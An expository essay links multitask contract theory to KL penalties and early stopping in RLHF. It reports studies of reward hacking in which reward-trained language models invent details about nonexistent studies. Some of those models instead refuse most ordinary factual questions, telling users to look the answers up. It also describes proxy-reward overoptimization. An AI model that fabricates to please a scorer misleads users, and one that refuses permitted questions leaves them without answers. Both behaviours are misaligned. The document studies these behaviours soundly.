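# Weak incentives in contract theory and regularized optimization in reward learning

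## Pay contracts, training rewards and what they leave unmeasured

Contract theory, a branch of economics, studies how one party can set payment terms so that another does what the first wants. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system changes its behaviour step by step to collect more of a numerical reward. In both fields, somebody has to choose a measure to reward, and it usually covers only part of what that person cares about. Contract theorists have shown that it can then be best to tie pay to the measure only weakly, or not at all. Machine-learning engineers have practices that look similar, such as stopping training early or penalizing a system for moving far from its starting point. The economists' argument may not be why those practices make sense, when they do.

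### A teacher and a language model

Around 1990, Americans were debating whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) used this debate to introduce their theory in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder and care more about their pupils' success. Opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills tested and neglect untested qualities such as curiosity, creative thinking, and the ability to speak and write well. They said a fixed salary would be better than pay based on such a narrow measure.

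Test-based incentives can also lead teachers to cheat. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the text of his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2016) recalled an investigation of Atlanta's public schools that found cheating on a 2009 test in 44 of 56 schools and held 178 teachers and principals responsible for correcting pupils' answers. Correcting answers raises the score without teaching anybody anything, whereas drilling pupils for a test is real work done at the expense of other work. Holmström thought teaching to the test was a larger issue than cheating in the debate over test-based pay.

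For the machine-learning case, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models from the Qwen and Llama families to earn high scores from a reward model, a second program that rates answers. They used two reward models, neither of which checked facts. The one built on Qwen favoured confident, specific detail, and the one built on Llama favoured a show of diligence. The researchers then asked the trained language models about some 300 studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that do not exist, where an honest answer admits that it cannot verify the thing.

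Models trained on the Qwen scores invented details in 97% to 100% of these tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. Models trained on the Llama scores invented details in only 17% and 30%, but the share of ordinary factual questions they left unanswered rose from 10% and 21% to 67% and 98%. They typically explained how to look the answer up instead. Neither set of scores measured whether an answer was true, much as a test score does not measure a student's curiosity.

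### The terms of a contract

Economists call the party who wants work done the principal and the party who does it the agent. Examples include a school district and a teacher, a client and a lawyer, and a patient and a doctor. The principal cannot watch everything the agent does, and the agent dislikes the work, at least beyond some amount. So the principal ties part of the pay to a result that both can observe.

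Measured output is the part of performance that a contract can use in this way, which for the teacher is the test scores. Unmeasured quality is whatever the principal values but no available measure captures, such as the pupils' curiosity. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give the example of a factory, where it is easy to count the pieces a worker makes but hard to tell how well he made them or how carefully he treated the machine.

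Economists use "the strength of an incentive" to mean the piece rate, which is the amount paid per unit of measured output. If a district paid a teacher 100 dollars for each point the class's average test score rose, the piece rate would be 100 dollars a point. A fixed salary has a piece rate of zero. An incentive is weak, or muted, when its piece rate is below the level that would be best if measured output were all that mattered. The teacher's rate of 100 dollars is therefore muted only if a district that cared about nothing but scores would pay more, such as 300 dollars.

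Default behaviour is what the agent does when no incentive depends on the measure. Teachers on a fixed salary still teach, including things that no test covers. A district that abolishes its bonus relies on this behaviour, so the value of a fixed salary depends on how good the behaviour is. If teachers did nothing without a bonus, a fixed salary would be a poor contract, however badly the tests measured education.

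Holmstrom and Milgrom formalized the opponents' complaint by showing that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when good, objective measures of output exist and agents respond strongly to pay. Pay affects how people divide their attention among their duties as well as how hard they work, so paying a lot for one duty draws attention away from the others.

### The terms of reward training

The second case is based on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fit language models to human preferences that nobody can write down as a rule. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps.

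1. Developers train a language model to answer questions, where it would otherwise merely continue a text.
2. They collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, and train a reward model to predict those judgements. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and the usual assumption is that a person is likelier to prefer one answer to another the further its score lies above the other's.
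3. The language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

The third step repeats many times. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, it ran for 600 rounds, each with 64 prompts and eight answers per prompt. Their reward models learned from the preferences of larger reward models, whereas Lambert's recipe uses human preferences.

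A policy is the rule by which a trained system acts. For a language model, it is a probability distribution over all possible answers to a given prompt. The reference policy is the policy at the end of the first step, before reward training. The proxy reward is the score that training raises, and true value is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this distinction in its formal description of training, where the designer would like to maximize a true reward function but cannot consult it, so training maximizes the expected score on a proxy.

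It is hard to tell whether training has reduced true value when nobody can measure it directly, and having people judge every answer at every stage would cost too much. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the common workaround, which dates from 2023. A large "gold" reward model replaces the human judge, a smaller reward model is trained to imitate it, and the policy is trained on the smaller model's scores. The gold scores then serve as a measure of true value, though an imperfect one, since they also come from a model. When Wang and colleagues compared their gold scores with the verdicts of unrelated language models, the two agreed on about 85% to 87% of answer pairs. That agreement is high enough to make a fall in gold reward informative, but small differences remain open to doubt.

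Overoptimization means raising the proxy reward past the point where true value stops rising or begins to fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a clear example from medicine, where the proxy reward came from rubrics, which are written lists of what a good answer should contain. The proxy and gold scores rose together for about 240 training steps. The gold score, measured on health questions of a different kind from those in training, then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the policy was worse than it had been at step 240. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the gold reward levelled off and stayed roughly flat, so overoptimization does not always lead to a decline.

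Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a system memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy may score very well even on new prompts, but the score leaves out some of what matters.

### How far a policy has moved

The standard measure of how far a new policy is from the reference policy it should stay near is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each possible output, it uses the natural logarithm of the output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the new policy's probabilities. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

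Suppose a user asks about a study that does not exist, and a language model has only two possible answers: it can admit that it cannot verify the study, or it can invent details. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy invents details with probability 0.9 and admits ignorance with probability 0.1. The divergence of the new policy from the old is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

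If training had changed nothing, both ratios would be 1, both logarithms would be 0, and so would the divergence.

If the reference policy had invented details only one time in a hundred, the same trained policy would have a divergence of 3.82 nats, more than ten times as much. KL divergence grows quickly when training makes rare outputs common, and it is infinite if the trained policy sometimes produces an output that the reference policy never would. It doesn't measure whether a change is good or bad, so raising the probability of the honest answer from 0.5 to 0.9 would give the same 0.368 nats.

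We can use this measure to define optimization pressure as how strongly training pursues the proxy reward relative to staying near the reference policy. Training diverges far from the reference policy for a small gain in proxy reward only when this pressure is high.

### Four practices and three claims about them

Engineers have several ways to limit how strongly a system optimizes an imperfect proxy reward. A KL penalty reduces the reward more the further the policy diverges from a reference policy. Early stopping ends training, or returns to an earlier checkpoint, while the proxy reward is still rising. Quantilization picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a base distribution's outputs instead of taking the single best. Reward clipping replaces any reward beyond a fixed limit with that limit.

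With each of these practices, the designer gives up some proxy reward, much as a district that uses weak incentives gives up some points on the test. If the designer knows that the proxy reward misses part of true value, does the economists' argument for weak incentives justify the practice, or does the practice rest on other grounds? An answer has to separate three claims that are easy to confuse: that the practice resembles a weak incentive, that it works, and that the economic argument justifies it.

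Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function that omits something important to a contract that does the same, and they apply the contract-theory argument for weak incentives to machines. A designer of self-driving cars can reward speed fairly reliably but can hardly reward courtesy to other drivers, so the designer may need to reward speed less strongly than is possible. They also note a seemingly serious difference, which is that a principal has to pay a human agent to set aside his own interests, while the designer of an AI system chooses its goal and pays it nothing. They argue that a conflict still arises as soon as the stated reward departs from what people value.

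Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, go further and call training on a reward model a precise instance of the multitask problem. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the system responds to the evaluation by dividing a limited budget of effort among the dimensions. From this they prove that the system will put too little effort into the dimensions the evaluation leaves out. The result depends heavily on the budget assumption. A teacher has limited hours, so time spent on drill is taken from discussion. Wang and Huang defend the same assumption for machines because all computation is finite, and they require only that the system behave as if it were dividing up a budget. The theorem assumes that confident detail and truthfulness compete in this way inside a language model, but whether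 they do is an empirical question. The theorem also shows only that a distortion exists, not how strong a designer should make the reward.

Experiments can show whether a practice works, meaning that true value, or the gold reward that stands in for it, ends up higher with the practice than without it. Popularity is weak evidence that a practice works. Lambert finds that most RLHF implementations use a KL penalty as of 2026, while *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists recent projects that leave it out.

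An employer can have a good reason for weak incentives that has nothing to do with what it cannot measure. Suppose an umbrella shop and a bank give their staff identical contracts with low commissions, and the contracts serve both employers well. The shop keeps commissions low because sales depend on the weather and the staff dislike an income that swings with it. This insures the staff against luck, and would be sensible even if the shop cared only about sales. The bank keeps commissions low to protect something it cannot measure, because high commissions would lead its staff to press unsuitable accounts on customers and damage its reputation.

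The same two explanations are possible in training. A KL penalty might help because a strong reward pulls the policy away from good qualities the reference policy already had, which is close to the bank's reason. Or it might help because the reward model scores text more accurately when the text resembles its training data, in which case the problem is inaccurate measurement rather than attention drawn from one task to another. Both explanations can justify the same penalty today but lead to different choices once the reward model improves.

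## The multitask model: when a weak incentive is the best one

Homeowners who hire a builder to remodel a kitchen seldom promise a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can badly disrupt a household. Buyers of commercial buildings often do promise one. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why such incentives are missing from some contracts, because the models of their day predicted far more incentive pay than employers and clients actually offered. They suggested that commercial construction is more standardized, so a commercial buyer can specify and check quality. A homeowner can check the completion date but has no good measure of courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and a bonus for speed would lead the builder to put less effort into them. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention another possible reason in a note, which is that homeowners often change their plans,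 and the changes would void the agreed date.

### The parts of the model

The agent chooses how much effort to put into each of his tasks. This list of efforts, t, costs him C(t), measured in money, and brings the principal a benefit B(t). Each additional unit of effort on a task costs the agent more than the last and benefits the principal less. The principal cannot see the efforts and may not see the benefit, but both sides see a signal equal to the effort on the measured task plus random noise with variance σ². If the signal is a teacher's test scores, the noise includes how many pupils had a cold on the day of the test.

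The agent's pay is a fixed salary plus a piece rate α times the signal. He dislikes uncertain pay, and r measures how much. He would accept a smaller sum for certain, and the difference between his expected pay and that sum is the risk premium, ½rα²σ², where σ² is the variance of the signal. Suppose a district pays a teacher 100 dollars for each point of the class average, luck moves that average by about 3 points either way (a variance of 9), and r is 0.001 per dollar. The premium is then ½ × 0.001 × 10,000 × 9 = 45 dollars. Doubling the piece rate would quadruple it to 180 dollars.

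The principal's expected profit is the benefit minus the expected pay. The contract is worth the expected pay to the agent, minus his effort cost and the risk premium. Expected pay cancels when we add the two, which leaves their joint surplus:

B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ²

The salary drops out because it affects how the two sides share the surplus but not its size. Both sides therefore gain from finding the piece rate that makes the surplus largest, but once the agent has signed, he chooses whatever efforts suit him best under that rate.

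Holmstrom and Milgrom had an argument for making pay a straight-line function of results. The economist James Mirrlees had shown in 1975 that, with noise of this kind, a principal can come as close as he likes to the ideal outcome by threatening a severe penalty for results so bad that a diligent agent would almost never produce them. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström called the example extremely unrealistic and attributed the problem to the assumption that the agent acts only once. A salesperson with a monthly target can watch her total grow. Once she has hit the target, or has no hope of hitting it, she may push orders into the next month. With straight-line pay, the next sale always earns her the same amount. In 1987 Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a straight-line contract is best for an agent who adjusts his effort continuously and whose dislike of risk does not depend on his wealth.

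### One measured task and one unmeasured task

Now let the agent have two tasks, with a signal for task 1 and none for task 2. Subscripts stand for slopes. B1 is the extra benefit from a little more effort on task 1, and B2 is the same for task 2. C11 and C22 are the rates at which the marginal cost of each task climbs as the agent does more of it. C12 is the amount by which more work on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, so a positive C12 means that the tasks compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best piece rate is

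α = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22))

Some scanned copies of the article lose the square on C12 in the denominator.

We can derive the formula from the agent's behaviour. Nobody pays him for task 2, so he works on it until its marginal cost reaches zero. An extra unit of effort on task 1 raises that marginal cost by C12, and he cuts effort on task 2 by C12/C22 to bring it back to zero. The principal gains B1 and loses B2·C12/C22, and the difference is the numerator. To get the extra unit of effort, the principal has to raise the piece rate by C11 − C12²/C22, which increases the risk premium and gives the denominator.

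The formula includes the interaction of the two tasks in the agent's costs, C12, but not their interaction in the principal's benefit. Basic skills and curiosity may well strengthen each other in a pupil's mind, but the best rate is lower because teaching one leaves the teacher less time or energy to teach the other. When teaching one makes the other easier to teach, C12 is negative and the best rate rises.

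### A worked example

Let x and y be departures from the agent's default efforts, with x on the measured task and y on the unmeasured one. His cost is

½x² + ½y² + s·x·y

where s, a number between −1 and 1, sets how strongly the tasks compete. The principal gains p for each unit of x and q for each unit of y.

The agent maximizes αx minus his cost. He sets y = −s·x, so he withdraws s units of unmeasured effort for every unit he adds to the measured task, and he chooses x = α/(1 − s²). Putting these into the joint surplus and maximizing over α gives

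α = (p − q·s) / (1 + rσ²(1 − s²))

An extra unit of measured effort brings in p and destroys q·s of unmeasured quality, so only the difference is worth paying for. Take p = 1, s = 0.5 and no risk, and count the surplus from zero under a fixed salary:

| Value of unmeasured effort, q | Best piece rate | Change in measured effort | Change in unmeasured effort | Surplus at the best rate | Surplus at a rate of 1 |
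|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1.33 | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.67 | +0.33 | 0.17 | −1.33 |

When q = 0, the best rate is 1, so any lower rate counts as muted. When q = 1, a rate of 1 does no better than a fixed salary, while a rate of 1/2 leaves both sides better off. When q = 2, each extra unit of measured effort destroys exactly as much value as it creates, so the principal should pay nothing for it, even though he can measure it perfectly.

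The negative rate at q = 3 fines the agent for output, and he could usually avoid the fine by spoiling or hiding some of what he made. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if he can lower his measured performance at no loss to himself, negative rates stop working and a rate of zero, which is a fixed salary, becomes best over a range of cases. In the example, that range is every q from 2 upwards. If he couldn't lower his measured performance this way, a fixed salary would be best only at q = 2.

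### Responsive agents

Since a fixed wage can be best even for agents who respond strongly to pay, it would be easy to conclude that a strong response is itself a reason for a weak incentive. The example does not bear this out. Multiply the agent's whole cost by a number k. A small k makes for a responsive agent, since x becomes α/(k(1 − s²)). The best rate is now

α = (p − q·s) / (1 + k·rσ²(1 − s²))

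Without risk, k has no effect on the best rate. With risk, a smaller k raises the best rate if it is positive, because the principal gets more effort for each unit of risk the agent bears. So a more responsive agent, one with a smaller k, never gets a lower rate as long as the best rate is not negative. For example, if q = 1 and rσ² = 1, the best rate is 0.29 for k = 1 and 0.47 for k = 0.1.

Responsiveness does increase the loss from setting the wrong rate. At q = 2, the best rate is zero for both agents. A principal who pays a rate of 1 loses 0.67 with the first agent and 6.7 with the second, who is ten times as responsive.

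This comparison holds s fixed. Raising s also makes measured effort respond more to pay, because the agent can shift effort away from the other task. In that case the best rate does fall, because the unmeasured task produces less value. With q = 1 and no risk, the best rate falls from 1 to 0.5 as s rises from 0 to 0.5.

### The home contractor

In the quadratic example, a fixed salary is optimal only for particular parameter values, or if the agent can spoil his own output. Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 shows that a fixed salary is optimal for a whole class of jobs, even if the agent is indifferent to risk.

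A builder spends m hours on the measured task, finishing on time, and u hours on the unmeasured one, doing the work with care. His cost of effort depends only on his total hours and is lowest at T hours, because he likes working up to that point and dislikes working beyond it. The homeowner benefits from more of either kind of work, but a job done with no care is worth nothing to her, even if it is finished on time. The best piece rate for finishing on time is then zero, which can be proved by comparing three cases.

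1. With a rate of zero, the builder works T hours and does not mind how he divides them. The homeowner asks for the division she likes best and gets it. The job has positive value, the builder's cost is at its minimum, and nobody bears any risk.
2. With a positive rate, an hour on the measured task earns something and an hour of care earns nothing, at the same cost. The builder moves every hour to the measured task. The job is worth nothing, and his cost is higher than before.
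3. With a negative rate, he spends no time on the measured task and T hours on care. The homeowner could have had that division under a fixed salary simply by asking for it, so she gains nothing from the fine.

In the third case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof, the builder works fewer than T hours. A fine on one task would not make him do that, but the conclusion holds whether or not he does.

Suppose the builder is happy to work eight hours and bears a cost of half the square of any departure from eight. Suppose also that u hours of care and m hours on speed are worth 10√(u(4 + m)) to the homeowner. Under a fixed salary, the homeowner asks for six hours of care and two on speed, and the surplus is 60. At a piece rate of 1, the builder works nine hours, all of them on speed, and the surplus is −0.5. Even a rate of one hundredth would leave no care, because the builder would earn more by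 spending every hour on speed.

### What each premise does

The proposition rests on four premises about the agent and the job:

1. The tasks compete for the agent's effort.
2. The agent does some unmeasured work without pay for it.
3. An agent who is indifferent between two ways of spending his time follows the principal's wishes.
4. The unmeasured task is essential, so that without it the rest is worthless.

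If the builder's care and punctuality did not compete for his effort, a bonus for punctuality would take nothing away from care. In the quadratic example, s = 0 when the tasks are independent, and the best rate is p/(1 + rσ²), which does not depend on q, the value of the unmeasured task. A principal may therefore do best to reward measured work at full strength even if he cares greatly about work he cannot measure. If measured work makes unmeasured work easier, as with s = −0.5, the best rate for q = 1 and no risk is 1.5, which is higher than measured output alone would justify. When tasks compete less than the builder's do, the best rate is usually low but not zero.

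Most earlier models assumed that the agent disliked all work and would do none without a bonus. If the builder were like that, he would do nothing for a fixed salary. A piece rate would be even worse, because it would make him punctual but careless, and careless work is worse for the homeowner than no work. The homeowner would therefore do better not to hire him.

The quadratic example shows more clearly how much depends on this premise. Suppose the agent's default effort on the unmeasured task is zero. Then y cannot fall, and with p = 1 and no risk the best rate is 1 for every value of q in the table. If his default effort on that task is a tenth of a unit and q is 2, a rate of 1 yields a surplus of about 0.35, compared with a loss of 0.67 before. The case for a weak incentive is therefore weaker when the agent would do less useful unmeasured work by default. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that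 what the agent would do unpaid can matter a great deal when there are several tasks, although it makes no difference in a model with one task.

Holmstrom (2016), in *Lecture Slides* for a course at MIT, complained that too many papers call agency models irrelevant because the models assume people don't like working. The models require only that the agent would stop working before the principal wants him to.

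**Following the principal's wishes.** Under a fixed salary, the builder does not care how he divides his eight hours, and the proof assumes that he divides them as the homeowner asks. Suppose instead that he finds detailed work tedious and spends one hour on care and seven on speed. The job is then worth about 33. A tiny fine for speed would move him to eight hours of care and raise the job's worth to about 57, so the fixed salary is no longer best. The assumption that he follows the homeowner's wishes is easy to overlook because he loses nothing by doing so, but the whole value of the fixed salary depends on it.

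If care is not essential, so that careless work is still worth something, a piece rate can be better than a fixed salary. Suppose the homeowner gains 1 for each hour spent on speed and 1.05 for each hour spent on care. A fixed salary yields eight hours of care, worth 8.4. A piece rate of 1 yields nine hours on speed at an extra cost of 0.5, for a surplus of 8.5. The fixed salary is better only if an hour of care is worth more than 1.0625.

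Whether any of these premises holds for a language model in training is a separate question, and the proof gives no help with it.

### Three reasons for a low rate

A rate of 0.5 in the quadratic example came from competition between tasks. Two other causes can produce exactly the same number.

One reason for a weak incentive is risk. With a single measured task and an effort cost of ½x², the best rate is 1/(1 + rσ²), or 0.5 when rσ² = 1. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the economics prize that Holmström shared with Oliver Hart, describes the two extremes. An agent who does not mind risk should take all the gains and pay the principal a flat fee, as a franchisee does. As risk or the agent's dislike of it grows without limit, the best contract approaches a fixed salary. In between, risk lowers the rate but doesn't normally bring it to zero.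 Holmstrom and Milgrom describe an exception, in which even the first moment of effort is unpleasant. Any incentive strong enough to get the agent started then imposes a minimum amount of risk, which may outweigh the benefit of the work and make the best rate zero.

The other cause is a measure that is misaligned with what the principal values. The economist George Baker made this argument in 1992 and returned to it in 2002. Holmström's lecture gives a simple case in which an agent can do real work or manipulate the measure. A unit of either raises the measure by one, but the principal values only the real work. Suppose the two activities do not compete and each costs half the square of the effort. At a piece rate of 1, the agent does one unit of each. The real work is worth 1, but the principal must compensate the agent for the cost of both activities, which is also 1, so there is no surplus.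 At a rate of 0.5, the agent does half a unit of each, the work is worth 0.5, the total cost is 0.25, and the surplus is 0.25. This is the highest surplus a linear contract can produce, and it is half of what real work alone could yield.

More generally, let p be the list of values of the agent's activities and g the list of their effects on the measure. With the same separable costs and no risk, the best rate is

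α = (p₁g₁ + p₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²)

The share of the ideal surplus that this rate achieves is the squared cosine of the angle between p and g. The rate achieves all of that surplus when the two lists point the same way, and none when they are at right angles, where the best rate is zero. The share does not depend on noise, so even a perfectly precise measure can deserve little weight, and Baker's later work used this to explain why contracts sometimes give precise measures little weight.

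In the formula, omitting a valuable activity from the measure has a different effect from including a worthless one. Suppose the measure records only the first activity, so that g is (1, 0), while the principal values both. The best rate is then p₁, the full value of the first activity, no matter what the second is worth. An omission lowers the rate only if effort on the measured activity comes at the expense of the omitted one. Including a worthless activity lowers the rate even when the activities don't compete for effort, because the principal pays for it. Wells Fargo's branch managers had steep sales goals and opened accounts that their customers had not asked for, which Holmström interprets as worthless activity of this kind.

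All three causes can give a rate of 0.5, so we can't tell the cause from the rate alone. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe in a note that one can choose the costs of manipulation so that the best contract is the same as the one for a noisy measure. But the remedies differ. Averaging the signal over a longer period reduces noise, so a principal who had lowered the rate because of risk could raise it. It wouldn't help if the agent neglects the unmeasured task or games the measure.

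Risk and competition can also work together. In his slides, Holmstrom considers an agent whose quantity the principal measures perfectly and whose quality he measures with noise. The best rates are

quality rate = p₁ / (1 + rσ²C11)

quantity rate = p₂ − rσ²·C12·(quality rate)

where task 1 is now quality and σ² is the noise in its measure. With the cost function from the worked example, s = 0.5 and both values equal to 1, a perfect measure of quality allows both rates to be 1. If rσ² = 1, the quality rate falls to 0.5 and the quantity rate to 0.75. As the noise grows without limit, the quality rate goes to zero and the quantity rate to 0.5, which is the worked example again.

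If the agent doesn't mind risk, both rates stay at 1 however noisy the measure of quality is. So when the principal has a noisy but unbiased measure of quality, a low rate on quantity is justified only if the agent dislikes risk. That condition isn't needed when the principal can't measure quality at all. The Academy adds that the multitask result overturns a rule from Holmström's 1979 work that pay should depend on any signal that carries new information about effort. The rule holds for a single task, but with several tasks the best contract may ignore an informative signal.

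### Restricting activities, splitting jobs and transferring ownership

An employer who cannot measure quality has options besides weak incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by making the alternatives less attractive. Prohibiting an alternative encourages the task without requiring the employer to measure it.

They model an agent who may use working time for private business. He does so until another hour of it would bring him less than an hour of the principal's work pays. Suppose that t hours of private business are worth 4√t to him and that each hour of his work is worth 1 to the principal. At a piece rate of 1, he spends 4 hours on private business, which are worth 8 to him and would have been worth 4 to the principal. Both sides gain if the principal allows this and adjusts the salary. At a rate of 0.4, he spends 25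 hours on it, which are worth 20 to him and would have been worth 25 to the principal. Forbidding private business is better at this rate, and at any other rate below 0.5.

Employers therefore impose stricter rules on employees whose incentives are weaker. A salesperson on commission can make personal calls from her desk, while a salaried clerk may not, because the commission gives the salesperson a reason to keep them short. Holmstrom and Milgrom interpret much of bureaucracy as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. They also find that an employer may do better to ban a more valuable activity than a less valuable one, if the more valuable one tempts the employee to spend too long on it.

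An employer can also divide the tasks between people. In their model of two identical agents with many small tasks, only one agent should be responsible for each task. One agent should take all the hard-to-measure tasks, with weak incentives and a lighter load, and the other should take all the easily measured ones, with strong incentives. In a school, one teacher would drill basic skills and earn a bonus for test scores, while another would teach writing and discussion on a salary. In the quadratic example, the first teacher no longer has any unmeasured work to neglect, so her best rate rises from 0.5 to 1.

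Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that an employer cannot make one person responsible for a product's quantity and another for its quality, because a worker can always trade speed for attention to detail on the same piece. They also acknowledge that their model leaves out tasks that help each other and assumes that measurement errors on different tasks are unrelated. If luck affected several tasks in the same way, the employer could give them to different people and compare the results to filter out some of the luck.

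Ownership can have a similar effect. Suppose the unmeasured task is looking after a shop's equipment and reputation. An employee gains nothing from these, so Holmstrom and Milgrom find that his best contract is a fixed wage. An independent contractor who owns the shop keeps whatever his care adds to its value, so he needs a strong incentive for current sales to keep him from being too cautious with his assets. In the quadratic example without risk, an agent who keeps the value of y should receive the full rate of 1 for x. But the owner also bears the risk of changes in the shop's value, so employment becomes the better arrangement as that risk grows or as he becomes more averse to it.

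### Qualifications from other work

Salaried employees have incentives even when their piece rate is zero. They want promotion and the good opinion of their superiors, and Holmström thinks such motives can be strong enough to make bonuses unnecessary. These motives can also be too strong. Superiors notice some kinds of performance more readily than others, so employees who want to advance favor visible work, much as employees with a bonus favor measured work. An employer who abolishes a bonus to protect unmeasured quality may therefore also need to weaken the incentive from promotions, for instance by basing them on seniority.

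Sometimes a supervisor can also judge unmeasured quality that a court cannot verify. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, studied firms that promise to reward such quality based on the supervisor's judgement, but may break the promise once the work is done. They show that a more accurate objective measure can lead the best contract to put more weight on subjective judgement, because the better measure makes the relationship more valuable and so gives the firm more to lose by breaking its promise. Better measurement of one part of the job can thus help the firm reward the part it cannot measure, a possibility the 1991 model leaves out.

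Weak pay for results has another drawback when the agent knows things that the principal does not. A principal can pay for inputs, such as hours worked or procedures followed, or for output. Raith, in *Specific Knowledge and Performance Measurement*, finds that pay for inputs exposes the agent to the least risk, but only pay for output encourages him to use his knowledge of which actions are worth taking. The best contract generally uses both. A builder who earns a fixed salary and follows the homeowner's plans exactly has no financial reason to tell her that they are unwise.

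The smooth formulas may also make choosing a rate look safer than it is. In *Multitask principal-agent problems*, Bond and Gomes (2009) analyse an agent whose several tasks can help or hinder each other, such as a manager who oversees several projects. They find that effort can become too concentrated, with too little risk-taking as a result. The best contracts in their setting are generally fragile, in that small changes in the underlying conditions can make the agent's effort collapse. In the quadratic example, a principal who gets the rate slightly wrong loses only a little. The builder's case is closer to Bond and Gomes's, since a bonus of any size wipes out his care.

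Prendergast (1999), in a survey of the field, used the multitask argument to predict that jobs in which people can easily shift effort between activities should lack explicit performance pay. But complex jobs are also likely to be noisier to measure, so the older theory of risk predicts weak incentives in them too. A test of the multitask argument therefore has to show that effort moves from the unrewarded task to the rewarded one.

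## Workplace tests of the trade between quantity and quality

The case for weak incentives holds only if rewarding measured output lowers unmeasured quality and weakening the reward restores it. Most studies test only what happens when an employer adds a reward. If quality then falls, quantity and quality probably compete for workers' effort, but an employer who wants to cut an existing reward also needs to know what workers will do without it.

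### The contracts that firms choose

Holmstrom and Milgrom cited evidence in 1991 about contracts, not effort. Anderson, and Anderson and Schmittlein, showed that electronics firms tend to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent representatives when parts of the job are hard to measure. Krueger, and Brickley and Dark, found that franchisees face strong incentives while managers of identical company-owned stores get no incentive pay. Both patterns fit the multitask theory.

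These contract patterns fit other theories too. The older theory of risk also predicts a salary when sales performance is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another explanation, that an independent representative can earn commissions on competing products, so a firm that measures his work badly may do better to hire him as an employee and forbid him to sell them. People who buy a franchise may also mind risk less than people who take a salaried job. Contracts alone don't show whether effort moved from one task to another, so this evidence can't test any single premise of the model.

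### A bonus for speed in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, measured that movement directly. They studied 126 workers who packed clocks and alarm devices or did simple assembly at five factories in Fujian, China. The factories counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of the products, and did not record who had made the ones they inspected. The researchers hired inspectors to check every unit, and the workers knew about neither the inspectors nor the experiment.

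After a baseline round of three to eight hours, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The target was on average 24% above normal output, and the offer usually lasted one working day. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped. The bonus came to about 40% of base pay, and its effects, compared with the encouraging letter alone, depended on how the factory normally paid its workers:

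| Usual pay | Change in hourly output | Change in defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Piece rate | +3.7% | no significant change |
| All workers | +16.2% | +72.4% |

This is mainly a test of competition between tasks, and the results for workers on fixed wages clearly support it. The results for workers on piece rates are less informative because their output hardly rose, so there was little reason for its quality to fall. Hong and colleagues suspect that these workers were already working near their limit.

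The percentages for defects may overstate the damage. They come from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate, and workers made no defects in about a quarter of the hours, so the researchers had to add a tiny constant to every observation. They report that the size of the constant does not affect the results. The raw averages rise less steeply. In the baseline round, workers made 0.9% of the mistakes they could have made, compared with 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. The difference between the letter and the bonus has a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

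A fall in quality also doesn't prove that the bonus was a bad idea. Suppose a worker completes 100 steps with the letter and makes 1.2 mistakes. With the bonus, he completes about 116 steps and makes about 1.9 mistakes. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the firm would lose by the change only if a mistake cost it more than 20 correct steps are worth. Hong and colleagues likewise find that output net of defects rose. The stronger objection to this particular bonus is that the firm paid about 40% more for 16% more output. But the researchers had set the bonus high enough to get a response and did not study whether it was profitable.

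The experiment also gives some evidence on unpaid quality. In the baseline round, workers made few defects even though they had almost no reason to fear that anyone would trace a defect to them. After the letter arrived, they worked about 9% faster, with no statistically significant increase in defects. So a modest increase in speed did not require them to take less care.

The swap between groups offers a small test of whether removing a reward restores quality. Half the workers received the bonus first and then returned to their usual pay. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between these workers' defect rates before and after the bonus. This is what the case for weak incentives predicts, but the evidence is limited because the bonus lasted only a day, the workers probably saw it as a one-off, and the study could have missed a small lasting change.

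### Workers who kept up their quality

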